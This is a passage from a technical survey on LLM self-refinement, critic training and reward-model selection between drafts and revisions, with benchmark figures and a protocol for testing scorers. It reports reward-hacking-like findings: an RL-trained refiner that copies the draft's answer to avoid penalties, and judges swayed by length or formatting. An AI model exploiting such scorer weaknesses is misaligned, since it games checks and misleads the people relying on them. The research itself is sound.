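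Suppose the steps so far are valid, but the generator would finish correctly only 20% of the time. An accurate outcome reward model gives a score of 0.2, which could be mistaken for a sign of an error in the steps. If the last step is instead labeled valid when at least one of 8 continuations succeeds, it usually gets the correct label, with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$. At a success rate of 5%, that probability is only 34%, so the labels are still too pessimistic where the generator is very weak.

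The researchers then cleaned the labels in several ways.

- If a step counts as right, so do all the steps before it.
- A continuation counts only if it uses the intermediate results it is supposed to confirm. Otherwise a solution could ignore a faulty step, reach the right answer anyway and make the step look valid.
- Right and wrong labels are equally common at each position in a solution. Without this balance, the model learned to call early steps right and late steps wrong.

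On 257 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, the automatic labels agreed with them 94% of the time.

With the 13B model on GSM8K, the stepwise reward model classified 81% of steps correctly, against 73% for the outcome reward model. The test labels came from the same procedure of sampling continuations, which may favor the stepwise model somewhat. On finished solutions, the outcome model was more accurate, at 85% against 80%. Havrilla and colleagues suspect this is partly because the outcome model has learned which problems the generator tends to fail. That can't help it compare two answers to the same problem, but it was slightly better at that too. GLoRe therefore uses the stepwise model to locate errors and the outcome model to choose the answer.

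### Two refiners that repair different drafts

GLoRe's global refiner takes the problem and the draft as input and may start from scratch. Each of its training pairs combines a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem. The local refiner also gets a marker in front of the first faulty step, and its training pairs reuse the stepwise labels. If step $i$ is the first wrong step of a solution, at least one continuation from step $i-1$ reached the right answer. That continuation becomes the target, so the local refiner learns to keep everything before the marker and rewrite the rest. A single model learned both tasks, with the marker at the start of the draft for global refinement.

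The table gives the share of wrong GSM8K drafts that each approach repaired.

| Refiner | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 20.3% | 28.1% |
| Local, with the error located by the outcome reward model | 18.2% | 26.2% |
| Local, with the error located by the stepwise reward model | 21.1% | 28.3% |
| Global or local (stepwise), whichever is right | 28.0% | 41.2% |

The last row counts a draft as repaired if either revision is right, so it assumes an oracle that chooses the right one. It also shows how little the two refiners' repairs overlap. For the 13B model, $28.1 + 28.3 - 41.2 = 15.2$, so both refiners repaired the same 15% or so of the wrong drafts, and each repaired about another 13% that the other did not.

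In one of the paper's examples, the draft is correct until a simple mistake in the last step. The local refiner corrects that step, while the global refiner has to solve the whole problem again. In another example, the steps are valid but lead to a division by a fraction, which the generator handles badly. The local refiner has to attempt the division again, but the global refiner can use a method that avoids it.

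The second example suggests placing the marker according to the generator's abilities rather than the logic. Havrilla and colleagues tried this by having the refiner continue from the step with the best chance of success. With the 7B model, this refiner repaired 14% of wrong drafts, compared with 21% for the ordinary local refiner. They attribute the lower rate to noise in the outcome model's scores of intermediate steps.

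### Why the refiners gained little without a reward model

On their own, the refiners barely improved accuracy. Always using the global revision lowered accuracy on GSM8K for the 7B model and raised it by at most one point for the 13B model. Yet the 13B refiner corrected 28% of the wrong drafts, or about 13% of all problems. It must therefore have replaced correct answers with wrong ones on about 12% of all problems, nearly a quarter of those the generator had solved. Using the answer key to refine only the wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10 points on average.

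A likely explanation is that every training pair began with a wrong draft, so the refiner never trained on a draft that it should leave alone. The local refiner did somewhat better when applied to every draft, probably because its marker also carries information about whether there is an error.

Havrilla and colleagues also tried to teach a refiner this restraint by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The refiner learned to copy the draft's answer, which always earns 0, whereas changing it risks a penalty. Accuracy stayed at the draft's 36%, and adding the outcome reward model's scores to the reward didn't help. A refiner trained on pairs of wrong and right solutions reached 39%.

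In the complete system, the outcome reward model chooses among the draft, the global revision and the local revision, so it also determines whether to refine at all. Accuracy for the 13B model rose from 53% to 65%. An oracle would have corrected 41.2% of the wrong answers and reached about 72%, so the reward model gained about 12 of the 19 possible percentage points.

Refinement beat best-of-three under the same reward model by about 8 points on GSM8K, which shows that the revisions were better candidates than extra samples. Best-of-three came much closer on SVAMP, a set of easier word problems. Both methods had three candidates, but refinement also required training a refiner and a stepwise reward model. The generator could also match refinement with many more samples, since reranking 96 of them brought the 13B model to 71%.

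In a side experiment, the paper's researchers trained two outcome reward models, each on samples from a different generator, and tested both models on both generators' solutions. On each generator's solutions, the model trained on the other generator's samples was 5 to 6 points less accurate. A selector's reward model may similarly lose accuracy on revisions if it was trained only on drafts.

GLoRe's figures are dated. Qwen3-8B, the generator in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, solves 94.6% of GSM8K without refinement, so refinement can add at most 5.4 points. GLoRe's finding that different kinds of refiner repair different drafts is more likely than its figures to carry over to harder problems.

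### Critics that learn from a stronger model's examples

The feedback in GLoRe is only a position in the draft. A written critique can contain much more information, but models don't automatically write useful ones. JETTS, a benchmark of judges at inference time, found that the judges' critiques did little to guide generators toward better answers. One remedy is to train a critic on examples from a stronger model.

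*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to critique and revise answers. A first model reads a question and an answer and writes an average of 8.4 criteria for that answer, each with a description of what the scores from 0 to 5 mean. A second model takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggested edit and a revised answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept those where two other strong models gave the same score.

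GPT-5 also compared each draft with its revision, using the criterion that had guided the revision. After training, a 7-billion-parameter version improved 73.17% of answers, left 20.11% unchanged and made 6.72% worse. Before training, it improved 69.49% and made 10.76% worse. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model made only 4.32% worse, so increasing model size alone also reduces the share of answers made worse.

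Training the model to write out its reasoning seems to help. A smaller version of the system improved 62.35% of answers when trained on revisions alone, and 73.54% when it also learned to write the score, the reason and the suggested edit.

These percentages are weaker evidence of overall quality than they seem, because the model that wrote the training examples also judged the results, and a revision that improves an answer on one criterion, such as clarity, may make it worse on another, such as accuracy. The procedure produces a separate revision for each criterion, so a reward model that scores whole answers could choose among these revisions and the draft.

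*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* uses one model, Agent-RRM, as both critic and reward model. Agent-RRM reads an agent's whole attempt at a task, including its searches and other tool calls, and writes an analysis, a short critique and a score between 0 and 1. It needs no answer key at inference time. It is Qwen3-8B trained on judgments by a 120-billion-parameter model. Further training with reinforcement learning improved its analyses and the calibration of its scores.

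When an untrained Qwen3-8B revised its attempts under these critiques, it improved on all 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First attempt | After the critique |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks for general assistants, text only) | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding information on websites) | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 56.7 |
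| GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.9 |

The AIME gain is three more solved problems out of 30. All the gains are relative to the first attempt, so they include any improvement a second attempt would bring without a critique. Agent-RRM could also score both attempts so that the system returns the better one, with little extra compute. But if Agent-RRM misinterprets a task, it may write a misleading critique and then give a high score to the revision that follows it.

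The paper's strongest agent uses the critiques only during training. It learns from both its first attempts and its revised ones, and reaches 43.7 on GAIA. For anyone who can retrain the generator, training on critiqued revisions may be a better use of a critic than revising every answer.

### Critics rewarded for the revisions they cause

A critic that imitates good examples never finds out whether its advice works. Several recent systems reward it for the result instead.

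1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The critic writes $N$ different critiques of it.
3. The refiner writes one revision for each critique.
4. A reward $R_j$ measures how well critique $j$ turned out.
5. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

This is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which normalizes each reward within its group:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}.$$

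All the critiques in a group are about the same draft and go to the same refiner, so differences in reward come from the critiques or from randomness in sampling.

Xu and colleagues use $N = 8$. They give the critic 1 point when the revision corrects a wrong label, −1 when it makes a right label wrong, and 0 otherwise. The critic also grades each draft from 0 to 2, and earns more reward for giving high grades to right drafts and low grades to wrong ones. They train the critic first, with the refiner frozen. Then they freeze the critic and train the refiner, with the same reward for correcting labels and the same penalty for making them wrong.

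The researchers compared ways of revising with the same generator on two versions of a Twitter dataset:

| Revision | Accuracy on MMSD2.0 | Accuracy on MMSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| By the generator, without a critique | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| With a critic trained on examples | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| With a critic also trained on the results of revision | 84.0 | 82.6 |

Revising without a critique lowered accuracy, and training the critic on results more than doubled the critic's gain on MMSD2.0. The reward for repairs and harms doesn't account for all of this improvement. Removing it lowered F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 83.1 to 82.6 on MMSD2.0 and from 80.7 to 79.4 on MMSD.

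The critic did worse on unfamiliar data. On RedEval, a set of Reddit posts, revision lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%. Revision found more of the sarcastic posts but also labeled more sincere ones as sarcastic. The system always returns the revision, even when the draft was better. A selector might have prevented some of these errors, and the critic's grade for the draft would have been an obvious signal to try.

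If a critic gets a reward of 1 for each repair and −1 for each harm, its average reward over all items is $r - h$, the gain from always revising. A system with a selector gains $a\,r - b\,h$ instead, so its critic should get $a$ for a repair and $-b$ for a harm. With the DPR selector of Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, these rewards would be 0.96 and −0.46, so the penalty for a harm would be about half the reward for a repair. The critics described here all train as if the system will use every revision, which probably makes them more cautious than they need to be with a good selector.

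Han and colleagues apply a finer reward scale to a single model that answers, checks its answer and revises only if the check fails. Correcting a wrong answer earns the highest reward. The penalty is small for a failed attempt to correct a wrong answer, larger for needlessly revising a right answer, and largest for making a right answer wrong. The researchers train the model to check before they train it to revise, so that the two learning signals don't interfere. The Qwen2.5-7B version averaged 48.03% over the eight benchmarks, well above Self-Refine's 38.35%. The original model averaged 43.55% and ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to 46.60%, so most of the improvement was available without the structured revision.

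### The critic has to fit the refiner

A reward that depends only on the revision's quality penalizes the critic when the refiner can't act on a correct critique. It also rewards the critic when a strong refiner ignores a useless critique and improves the text anyway.

Kim and colleagues address this for writing and research reports, where no answer key exists. Their judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the refiner followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the result still fits the task. Its final score, from 1 to 10, is called TAIScore and serves as the critic's reward. A judge from another company chose the same best critique for 89.5% of 200 prompts, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which judge is used.

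To test whether a critic has to match its refiner, they trained three critics from the same starting point, each with a different refiner. They used each critic's revisions to train the same Qwen3-8B generator. The generator's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, rose by 2.29 points with the critic fitted to a 3B Llama model, by 2.75 with the one fitted to Qwen3-4B, and by 3.63 with the one fitted to Qwen3-8B itself. Critics can transfer to other models, but the gain was more than a third smaller with the worst match.

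The fit also worsens when the generator changes. Li and colleagues studied agents that shop online, do household tasks in a text world, run simulated experiments and search for answers. As training progressed, the agents' typical failures shifted from basic mistakes in using the environment to poor planning. Their system, ECHO, therefore updates the critic along with the agent. In the shopping environment, general advice fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while advice about specific errors rose from 13% to 42%.

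Freezing the critic lowered the final scores in all four environments. With Qwen3-4B, the shopping score fell from 90.03 to 83.60. The score for simulated experiments fell from 82.88 to 68.58, below the 79.14 the agent reached when it trained without a critic. Someone who replaces the generator in a finished system should therefore retest the critic as well as the reward model.

ECHO's reward also deals with drafts that are already good. With scores between 0 and 1, a change from $s_0$ to $s_1$ earns the critic

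$$R = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}.$$

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. A drop in the score incurs a penalty equal to the reward for the same rise. Without this weighting, the critic got less reward for finding the last small flaw, and the shopping score fell from 90.03 to 86.69.

### Separate the critique's effect from that of a second attempt

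A revision can be better than its draft just because the model worked on the task twice. Kim and colleagues measured this by giving Qwen3-8B the same drafts, which averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, and changing only the feedback.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text, from the critic trained with TAIScore | +0.55 |
| A critique from an untrained 120B model | +1.49 |
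| From an 8B critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | +1.90 |
| From an 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| From an 8B critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

Refining without a critique achieves about a third of the best critic's gain. The rest depends on whether the critique was written for the text being revised, since a critique of a different text was worse than none. The trained 8B critic also beat an untrained critic 15 times its size.

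Li and colleagues ran a similar control for ECHO. After a first attempt, the agent made eight more, either without critiques or with a separate critique guiding each one. Late in training, retrying without critiques raised the average shopping score by 0.23 points, while retrying with them raised it by 7.54. For the simulated experiments, the gains were 0.34 without critiques and 3.78 with them.

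This test favors the critic in two ways. First, the critic sees the official score of the first attempt and is told to offer no advice if that score is perfect. The score therefore shows when to refine, which GLoRe's refiners could not determine. A deployed system would have to use a reward model's estimate instead of the official score. Second, the test compares average scores, which fresh attempts are not expected to raise. To be worth using, a critic has to beat best-of-n on the eight fresh attempts.

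## Choose the reward model and test it on drafts and revisions

For any given refiner, the gain from selection depends on the share $a$ of repairs that the reward model accepts and the share $b$ of harms that it accepts. Published benchmark scores are poor evidence about either rate, because many benchmarks compare answers from different models, while the selection step compares two versions of one text. General evidence can narrow the choice of reward model, but the builder still has to measure $a$ and $b$ on the system's own pairs of drafts and revisions.

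### Why the pair is hard to score

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show two answers to why leaves change color in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is long, uses bold text and several paragraphs, and credits the colors to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference implies a 50.4% chance that people would prefer the false answer. The scores were so close that a slight bias toward formatting was enough to decide the choice.

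A draft and its revision are usually much closer than these two answers, and accuracy falls as the gap in quality shrinks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 compared pairs of chatbot answers that already had reference scores. It chose the better answer in 94.1% of pairs with a large gap and 66.3% of pairs with a small one.

Judges are also less consistent on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text both times for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest ones. Brocai and Becker argue that this matters little when the aim is to rank many texts, since the flips average out. A selection step gets only one pair per query, so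 its flips can't average out. If the two versions are almost equally good, a wrong choice does little harm. The risk is greater when two versions look alike but differ completely in value, like the two ticket programs, where one changed line separates a wrong answer from a right one.

Later revisions are harder to judge than the first. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) used one model to rewrite an answer repeatedly and compare each new version with the last, stopping when the model picked the old one. They then repeated every comparison ten times with the positions shuffled. The repeats matched the original verdict 100% of the time for the first revision and 80% by the fourth. For the comparison that ended the chain, agreement was near 50%, so the decision to stop was close to random. These figures measure only consistency, so the judge could still be wrong even where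 the repeats all agreed.

Unimportant differences between a draft and its revision are often the easiest to detect. When Cayir and colleagues let the refiner run without a judge, the answers grew wordier with each round. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will then accept revisions whether or not they fix anything.

### Ways to score two versions

| Method | Work for one pair | In its favor | Main weakness |
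|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Two passes | Cheap, and order has no effect | Ties or noise on close pairs |
| Pairwise judge, both orders | Two written verdicts | Compares the changed passage directly | Irrelevant differences can sway it |
| Process reward model | A score for every step | Shows where the versions diverge | The result depends on how the steps combine |
| Repeated verdicts, averaged | Two verdicts per repetition | Reduces random variation | Leaves systematic errors in place |
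| Executable check | One run per version | Wording and format have no effect | Covers only what the check tests |

The evidence favors asking a prompted judge which version is better over asking it to score each one. Landesberg tried both on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored the two answers separately from 0 to 100, they tied in 59.8% of pairs, largely because it used only about 20 different values. Choosing by these scores captured 21.1% of the gain that a perfect choice would have had over a random one. Direct comparison tied in 3.9% of pairs and captured 61.2% of that gain. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate the totals, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. A trained reward model outputs a continuous number and rarely ties, so the result applies mainly to judges that write a score.

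*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also favors comparisons for rating whole systems, but it measured an average advantage of 8.6 points for the answer in first position, and up to 25 points for some systems. Putting the revision in the less favored position won't fix this, because the favored position can change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order, it picked the first text 97% of the time on Brocai and Becker's school texts and 3% of the time on the student essays.

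Asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders shows whether its verdict depends on the order. If the two verdicts differ, the system can keep the draft or use another method to decide. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a fallback in which the judge grades each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the answer with the higher grade wins. For one draft and one revision, this takes at most four judge calls.

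Comparisons are also more vulnerable to features that judges like but that don't improve an answer. When *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added such features, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and separate scores in only 9%. This is a serious problem for revisions because refiners add such features without anyone intending it. A pairwise judge may thus be better at noticing a corrected figure but also more easily swayed by new headings.

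*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep a judge sensitive to the differences between two answers without letting immaterial ones distract it. The judge lists the differences, marks each as material or immaterial, writes criteria based on the material ones, and applies them to both answers before giving a verdict. In training, it was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the reward was larger the more closely its listed differences and criteria matched a reference list. This stops it from picking the right answer because of its length and giving a better reason afterwards.

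The 8B version scored 73.1% on the chat part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a scorer responds to content rather than style, while GPT-4o scored 67.2%. On the easier chat pairs of RewardBench, a standard test of preferences, the 8B version scored 89.4% and GPT-4o 96.1%. An ordinary text comparison can list the changes between a draft and its revision, so the judge only has to identify which ones matter.

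For tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it's probably better to train a scorer on correctness than on preference. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that selectors trained to predict whether each version was right were more accurate on average than selectors trained to predict which version was preferable, even when ties were allowed.

A process reward model scores each step, and the usual ways of combining those scores depend on length. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.46 for fifteen, so a revision that spells out more of its reasoning scores lower even if none of its steps is weak. Taking the minimum reduces this problem but can create ties. When the revision keeps the opening steps, a model that scores each step from the preceding text gives those steps the same scores in both versions. If one of them has the lowest score, the minimum stays the same however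 much the later steps improve. Comparing only the steps after the first change avoids both problems when the two endings are of similar length. In GLoRe, the outcome reward model was slightly better at choosing between finished solutions, so a process model isn't the obvious choice here even in mathematics.

Averaging repeated verdicts helps if the errors are random. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 68% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the judge misreads the problem the same way each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also distinguishes stable verdicts from large differences in score. A judge can consistently pick the same winner even though the average scores it gives the two answers separately are almost equal.

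Executable checks are best where they exist. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a program that checks whether an airline-booking agent left the database in the correct state. On 80 attempts, the judge approved 10% of those the program failed and rejected 21% of those the program passed. The judge's errors recurred on the same tasks, with all four wrong approvals coming from one task and all eight wrong rejections from two. Executable checks can be narrow, though. The same benchmark also checks what the agent told the customer, but that check applied to only 4 of the 80 attempts.

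### Length and format bias

FsfairX, the reward model in the autumn example, chose correctly in 95.1% of RewardBench pairs where the better answer was longer and in 77.9% of those where it was shorter. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five other reward models on chatbot answers where style conflicts with what people preferred. Four of the five agreed with people less than half the time, and one only 20.3% of the time. Every pair in that set has such a conflict, so the figures exaggerate the error on ordinary pairs, but they do show what happens when a refiner makes a worse answer look better.

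The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001, under which a revision 300 characters longer than the draft has to score 0.3 higher before the penalty to tie with it. They also tested locally weighted regression, which estimates how much length contributes to the score and subtracts that amount.

The paper's own method, CIRM, finds neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median activity on a validation set, so that both answers look alike on those features. The change affects fewer than 2% of the neurons and needs no retraining.

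The table gives FsfairX's accuracy in percent. The last two columns are from RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs.

| Correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 |
| Weighted regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 |
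| CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 |

CIRM avoids the losses of the other methods mostly by changing very little. It did better on a smaller reward model, raising accuracy on Hard pairs from 45.68% to 47.59%. The length penalty loses two to six points where the longer or more elaborate answer is better and gains seven to ten where it isn't. The regression reverses the bias on RM-Bench.

BiasReducer edits only the last layer of the reward model. If the score is $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of an answer, the method finds the direction $C$ in which $h$ varies with a feature such as length or confident tone. It then removes part of the weight along that direction:

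$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, moving an answer's representation along $C$ no longer changes its score. Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ for each feature so that accuracy on ordinary preference data drops by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, they rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking requires answers and scores but no labels, so a builder could run it on logged drafts and revisions. Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and by 18.0 points on the style-conflict set. In best-of-n selection, the edited reward model also chose less wordy and less flattering answers.

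None of these corrections can distinguish a revision that is longer because of padding from one that is longer because it supplies a missing step. A strict length penalty suits a refiner that mostly pads, but it would be harmful in a system that usually repairs drafts by completing unfinished derivations.

### Strong benchmark scores can hide weak selection

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, which tests judges by how much they improve a generator's output. It covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, eight generators and three tasks: choosing among finished answers, guiding a step-by-step search, and writing critiques for refinement. The problems come from mathematics, programming and instruction following.

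For the first task, each generator writes one answer by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) and samples nine more. The benchmark then computes the judge's normalized helpfulness,

$$\frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}},$$

where each $p$ is the average performance of the answers chosen that way. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge gets less than 0 if the system would do better without it. With one draft and one revision, the draft takes the place of the greedy answer and the measure becomes $a - b\,h/r$. For the DPR selector of Kashani Motlagh and colleagues it is 0.81, but always revising already gives 0.67, so a high value may be mostly the refiner's doing.

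| Scorer | Normalized helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best of three reward models | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

In JETTS, the small Skywork judge captured less than a quarter of the large one's gain, although the two differ by only 4 points on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often succeed by recognizing a style, whereas all the answers in a JETTS problem come from one generator. A draft and its revision resemble the answers in a JETTS problem, especially when one model writes both.

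Judges helped most with instruction following and less with mathematics. In programming, where running tests is often an option, they mostly made results worse. In mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the generator made results worse on average, and no judge reliably beat majority voting.

In the refinement task, the generator revised its greedy answer up to nine times using the judge's critiques, and the judge then chose among all the versions. Zhou and colleagues divided the result by the better of two baselines, the greedy answer and the judge's choice among ten ordinary samples. The six judges that could write critiques scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so refinement did not beat the better baseline with any of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the generator that revised the most, the judges chose the original answer more often than any single revision. Some judges gave high scores to wrong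 answers that were easy to follow, and criticized the style of correct answers until the generator made them wrong.

These judges and generators date from 2024, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current models, but the reason to test on answers from the same generator still holds.

Landesberg found a related problem with validating a judge by its correlation with reference scores. The correlation across all prompts can overstate how well the judge selects, because selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Over 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47, but most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts received better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the best of four by score captured 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

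### What share of the accepted outputs is right

A reward model that is usually right can still accept mostly wrong outputs if right ones are rare. Suppose a share $p$ of the generator's outputs is right. The reward model accepts a share $t$ of the right outputs, its true-positive rate, and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate. It therefore accepts $p\,t$ right outputs and $(1-p)\,f$ wrong ones, and the share of right outputs among those it accepts, the precision, is

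$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$:

| Base accuracy $p$ | Precision | Precision minus $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

On hard problems, the false-positive rate $f$ matters most. At $p = 0.1$, accepting every correct output ($t = 1$) would raise the precision only from 0.33 to 0.36, while halving $f$ would raise it to 0.50.

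*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the last column as the verifier gain. If a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an output, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision as the attempt limit rises, and more samples cannot raise it further. Stroebl and colleagues analyzed this limit of imperfect verifiers in 2024. Lu and colleagues ran the sampling procedure with 144 generator-verifier pairs, and the predicted gains matched the actual ones well by ten attempts.

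Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from another family checked them, such as Llama checking Qwen's solutions. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying other families' solutions, but they were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, including their own. A second check by the same model probably adds little in part because recent reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs, and Llama 3 in only 1–2%. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

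This is a reason to use a reward model from a different family than the generator, but the refiner's family matters too. If the reward model shares a family with the refiner but not the generator, it will probably overrate wrong revisions more than wrong drafts, which raises $b$. Judges' known bias toward their own text would instead favor the draft, but there is less evidence for that bias where correctness can be checked. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models accepted a verified fix to their own draft less often than a fresh model would, and found little or no such effect.

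The precision formula also works for pairs. Among the pairs where exactly one version is right, the revision is the right one in a share $r/(r+h)$. Putting this in place of $p$, and $a$ and $b$ in place of $t$ and $f$, gives

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + b\,h},$$

the share of repairs among the accepted revisions that changed whether the answer was right. It exceeds one half exactly when $a\,r > b\,h$, the condition for selection to beat always keeping the draft. The DPR selector reached 86%. If a strong generator suffers nine harms for every repair, a reward model with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ reaches only 33%, and the system would do better to return every draft.

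Knowing $t$ and $f$ is not enough to calculate $a$ and $b$. Suppose a verifier labels each version right or wrong, and the system uses the revision only if it alone is labeled right. If the two labels were independent, $a$ would be $t(1-f) = 0.72$ and $b$ would be $f(1-t) = 0.02$. But the versions share most of their text, so a verifier that labels one right will tend to label the other right too. That produces more ties and lowers both rates by an unknown amount, so the test has to use real pairs.

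### Test the scorer on the system's own pairs

*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the scorer. Its systems draft an answer, revise it once using the scorer's feedback, and return the revision only if the same scorer prefers it. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and a general-purpose judge as the scorer, a larger model preferred the results to ordinary answers 48.0% of the time, counting ties as half. Using this selection step was worse than having none. The figure rose to 59.0% with UCoE, the paper's method of building and testing a scoring program for each kind of task. UCoE also gives different feedback and stores successful repairs, so the scorer's choices account for only part of the difference.

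A test of a scorer can proceed as follows.

1. On the labeled sample that gave $r$ and $h$, calculate $a$ and $b$ separately for revisions that are longer and shorter than their drafts.
2. Take outputs known to be good, plant one flaw in each, and check that the sound version wins.
3. Rewrite good outputs so that only their length or format changes, and check that the scores hardly move.
4. Remove the property that the scorer is supposed to measure, and check that the score changes.
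5. Once the system is running, record every decision and have an independent scorer or a person grade a sample of the pairs.

For step 2, the flawed version should differ from the sound one only in the flaw. *HARVE* (2026) offers a usable standard, in which the flawed answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the good one, contains one specific flaw and still reads as plausible. Reviewers fix or discard pairs that fail. UCoE deletes required content, adds an unsupported claim or adds irrelevant material, and includes further types of flaw for each benchmark. It then picks the scoring program whose worst result on any type is best, because a program with a high average can still miss one kind of error completely. In two cases where Xu, Zhang and colleagues replaced a scorer after this test, the new one was also better at choosing between real pairs, by 10.2 and 4.7 points. These results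 are encouraging, but planted flaws are useful only to the extent that they resemble the refiner's actual mistakes.

Step 3 does the reverse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) builds such tests from 500 human-rated examples for each type of bias, including length, citations, flattery and emotional tone. It controls for length when testing the other biases, because an apparent preference for citations could otherwise be a preference for longer answers.

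Step 4 comes from Wang and Qi, who tried it on a judge in their own company's platform. The judge rated the diversity of training data and was supposed to lower the score when a few examples dominated. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the imbalance, and still did so when the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. Nobody had noticed the failure because the score looked plausible. Nine of 37 configurations failed this way, all with the smallest of three judge models. A more explicit rule that capped the score at 0.10 when one source made up more than half the data fixed the problem.

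The equivalent test for a selection step is to replace the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, or the right final answer with a wrong one. If the score doesn't change, the reward model isn't using the part that was replaced. Wang and Qi also recommend measuring a verifier's agreement with a trusted check by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. With plain accuracy, a verifier that accepts every output would score 90% whenever 90% of the outputs are right.

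Some checks need no labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests whether a judge contradicts itself when the outputs change order or when it scores them directly instead of comparing them. One run takes 19,500 judgments, which would take human experts 100 days and about $82,000 by the paper's estimate. Such a test can eliminate an erratic judge early, but a judge that always picks the longer version would pass.

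Xu, Zhang and colleagues give a good example of step 5. They recorded every decision UCoE made on WritingBench and had Critic-7B grade both the draft and the revision from 1 to 10. Critic-7B was not used to build the scorer or make the decisions. Critic preference is the share of revisions that Critic-7B graded above the draft, with ties counting as half.

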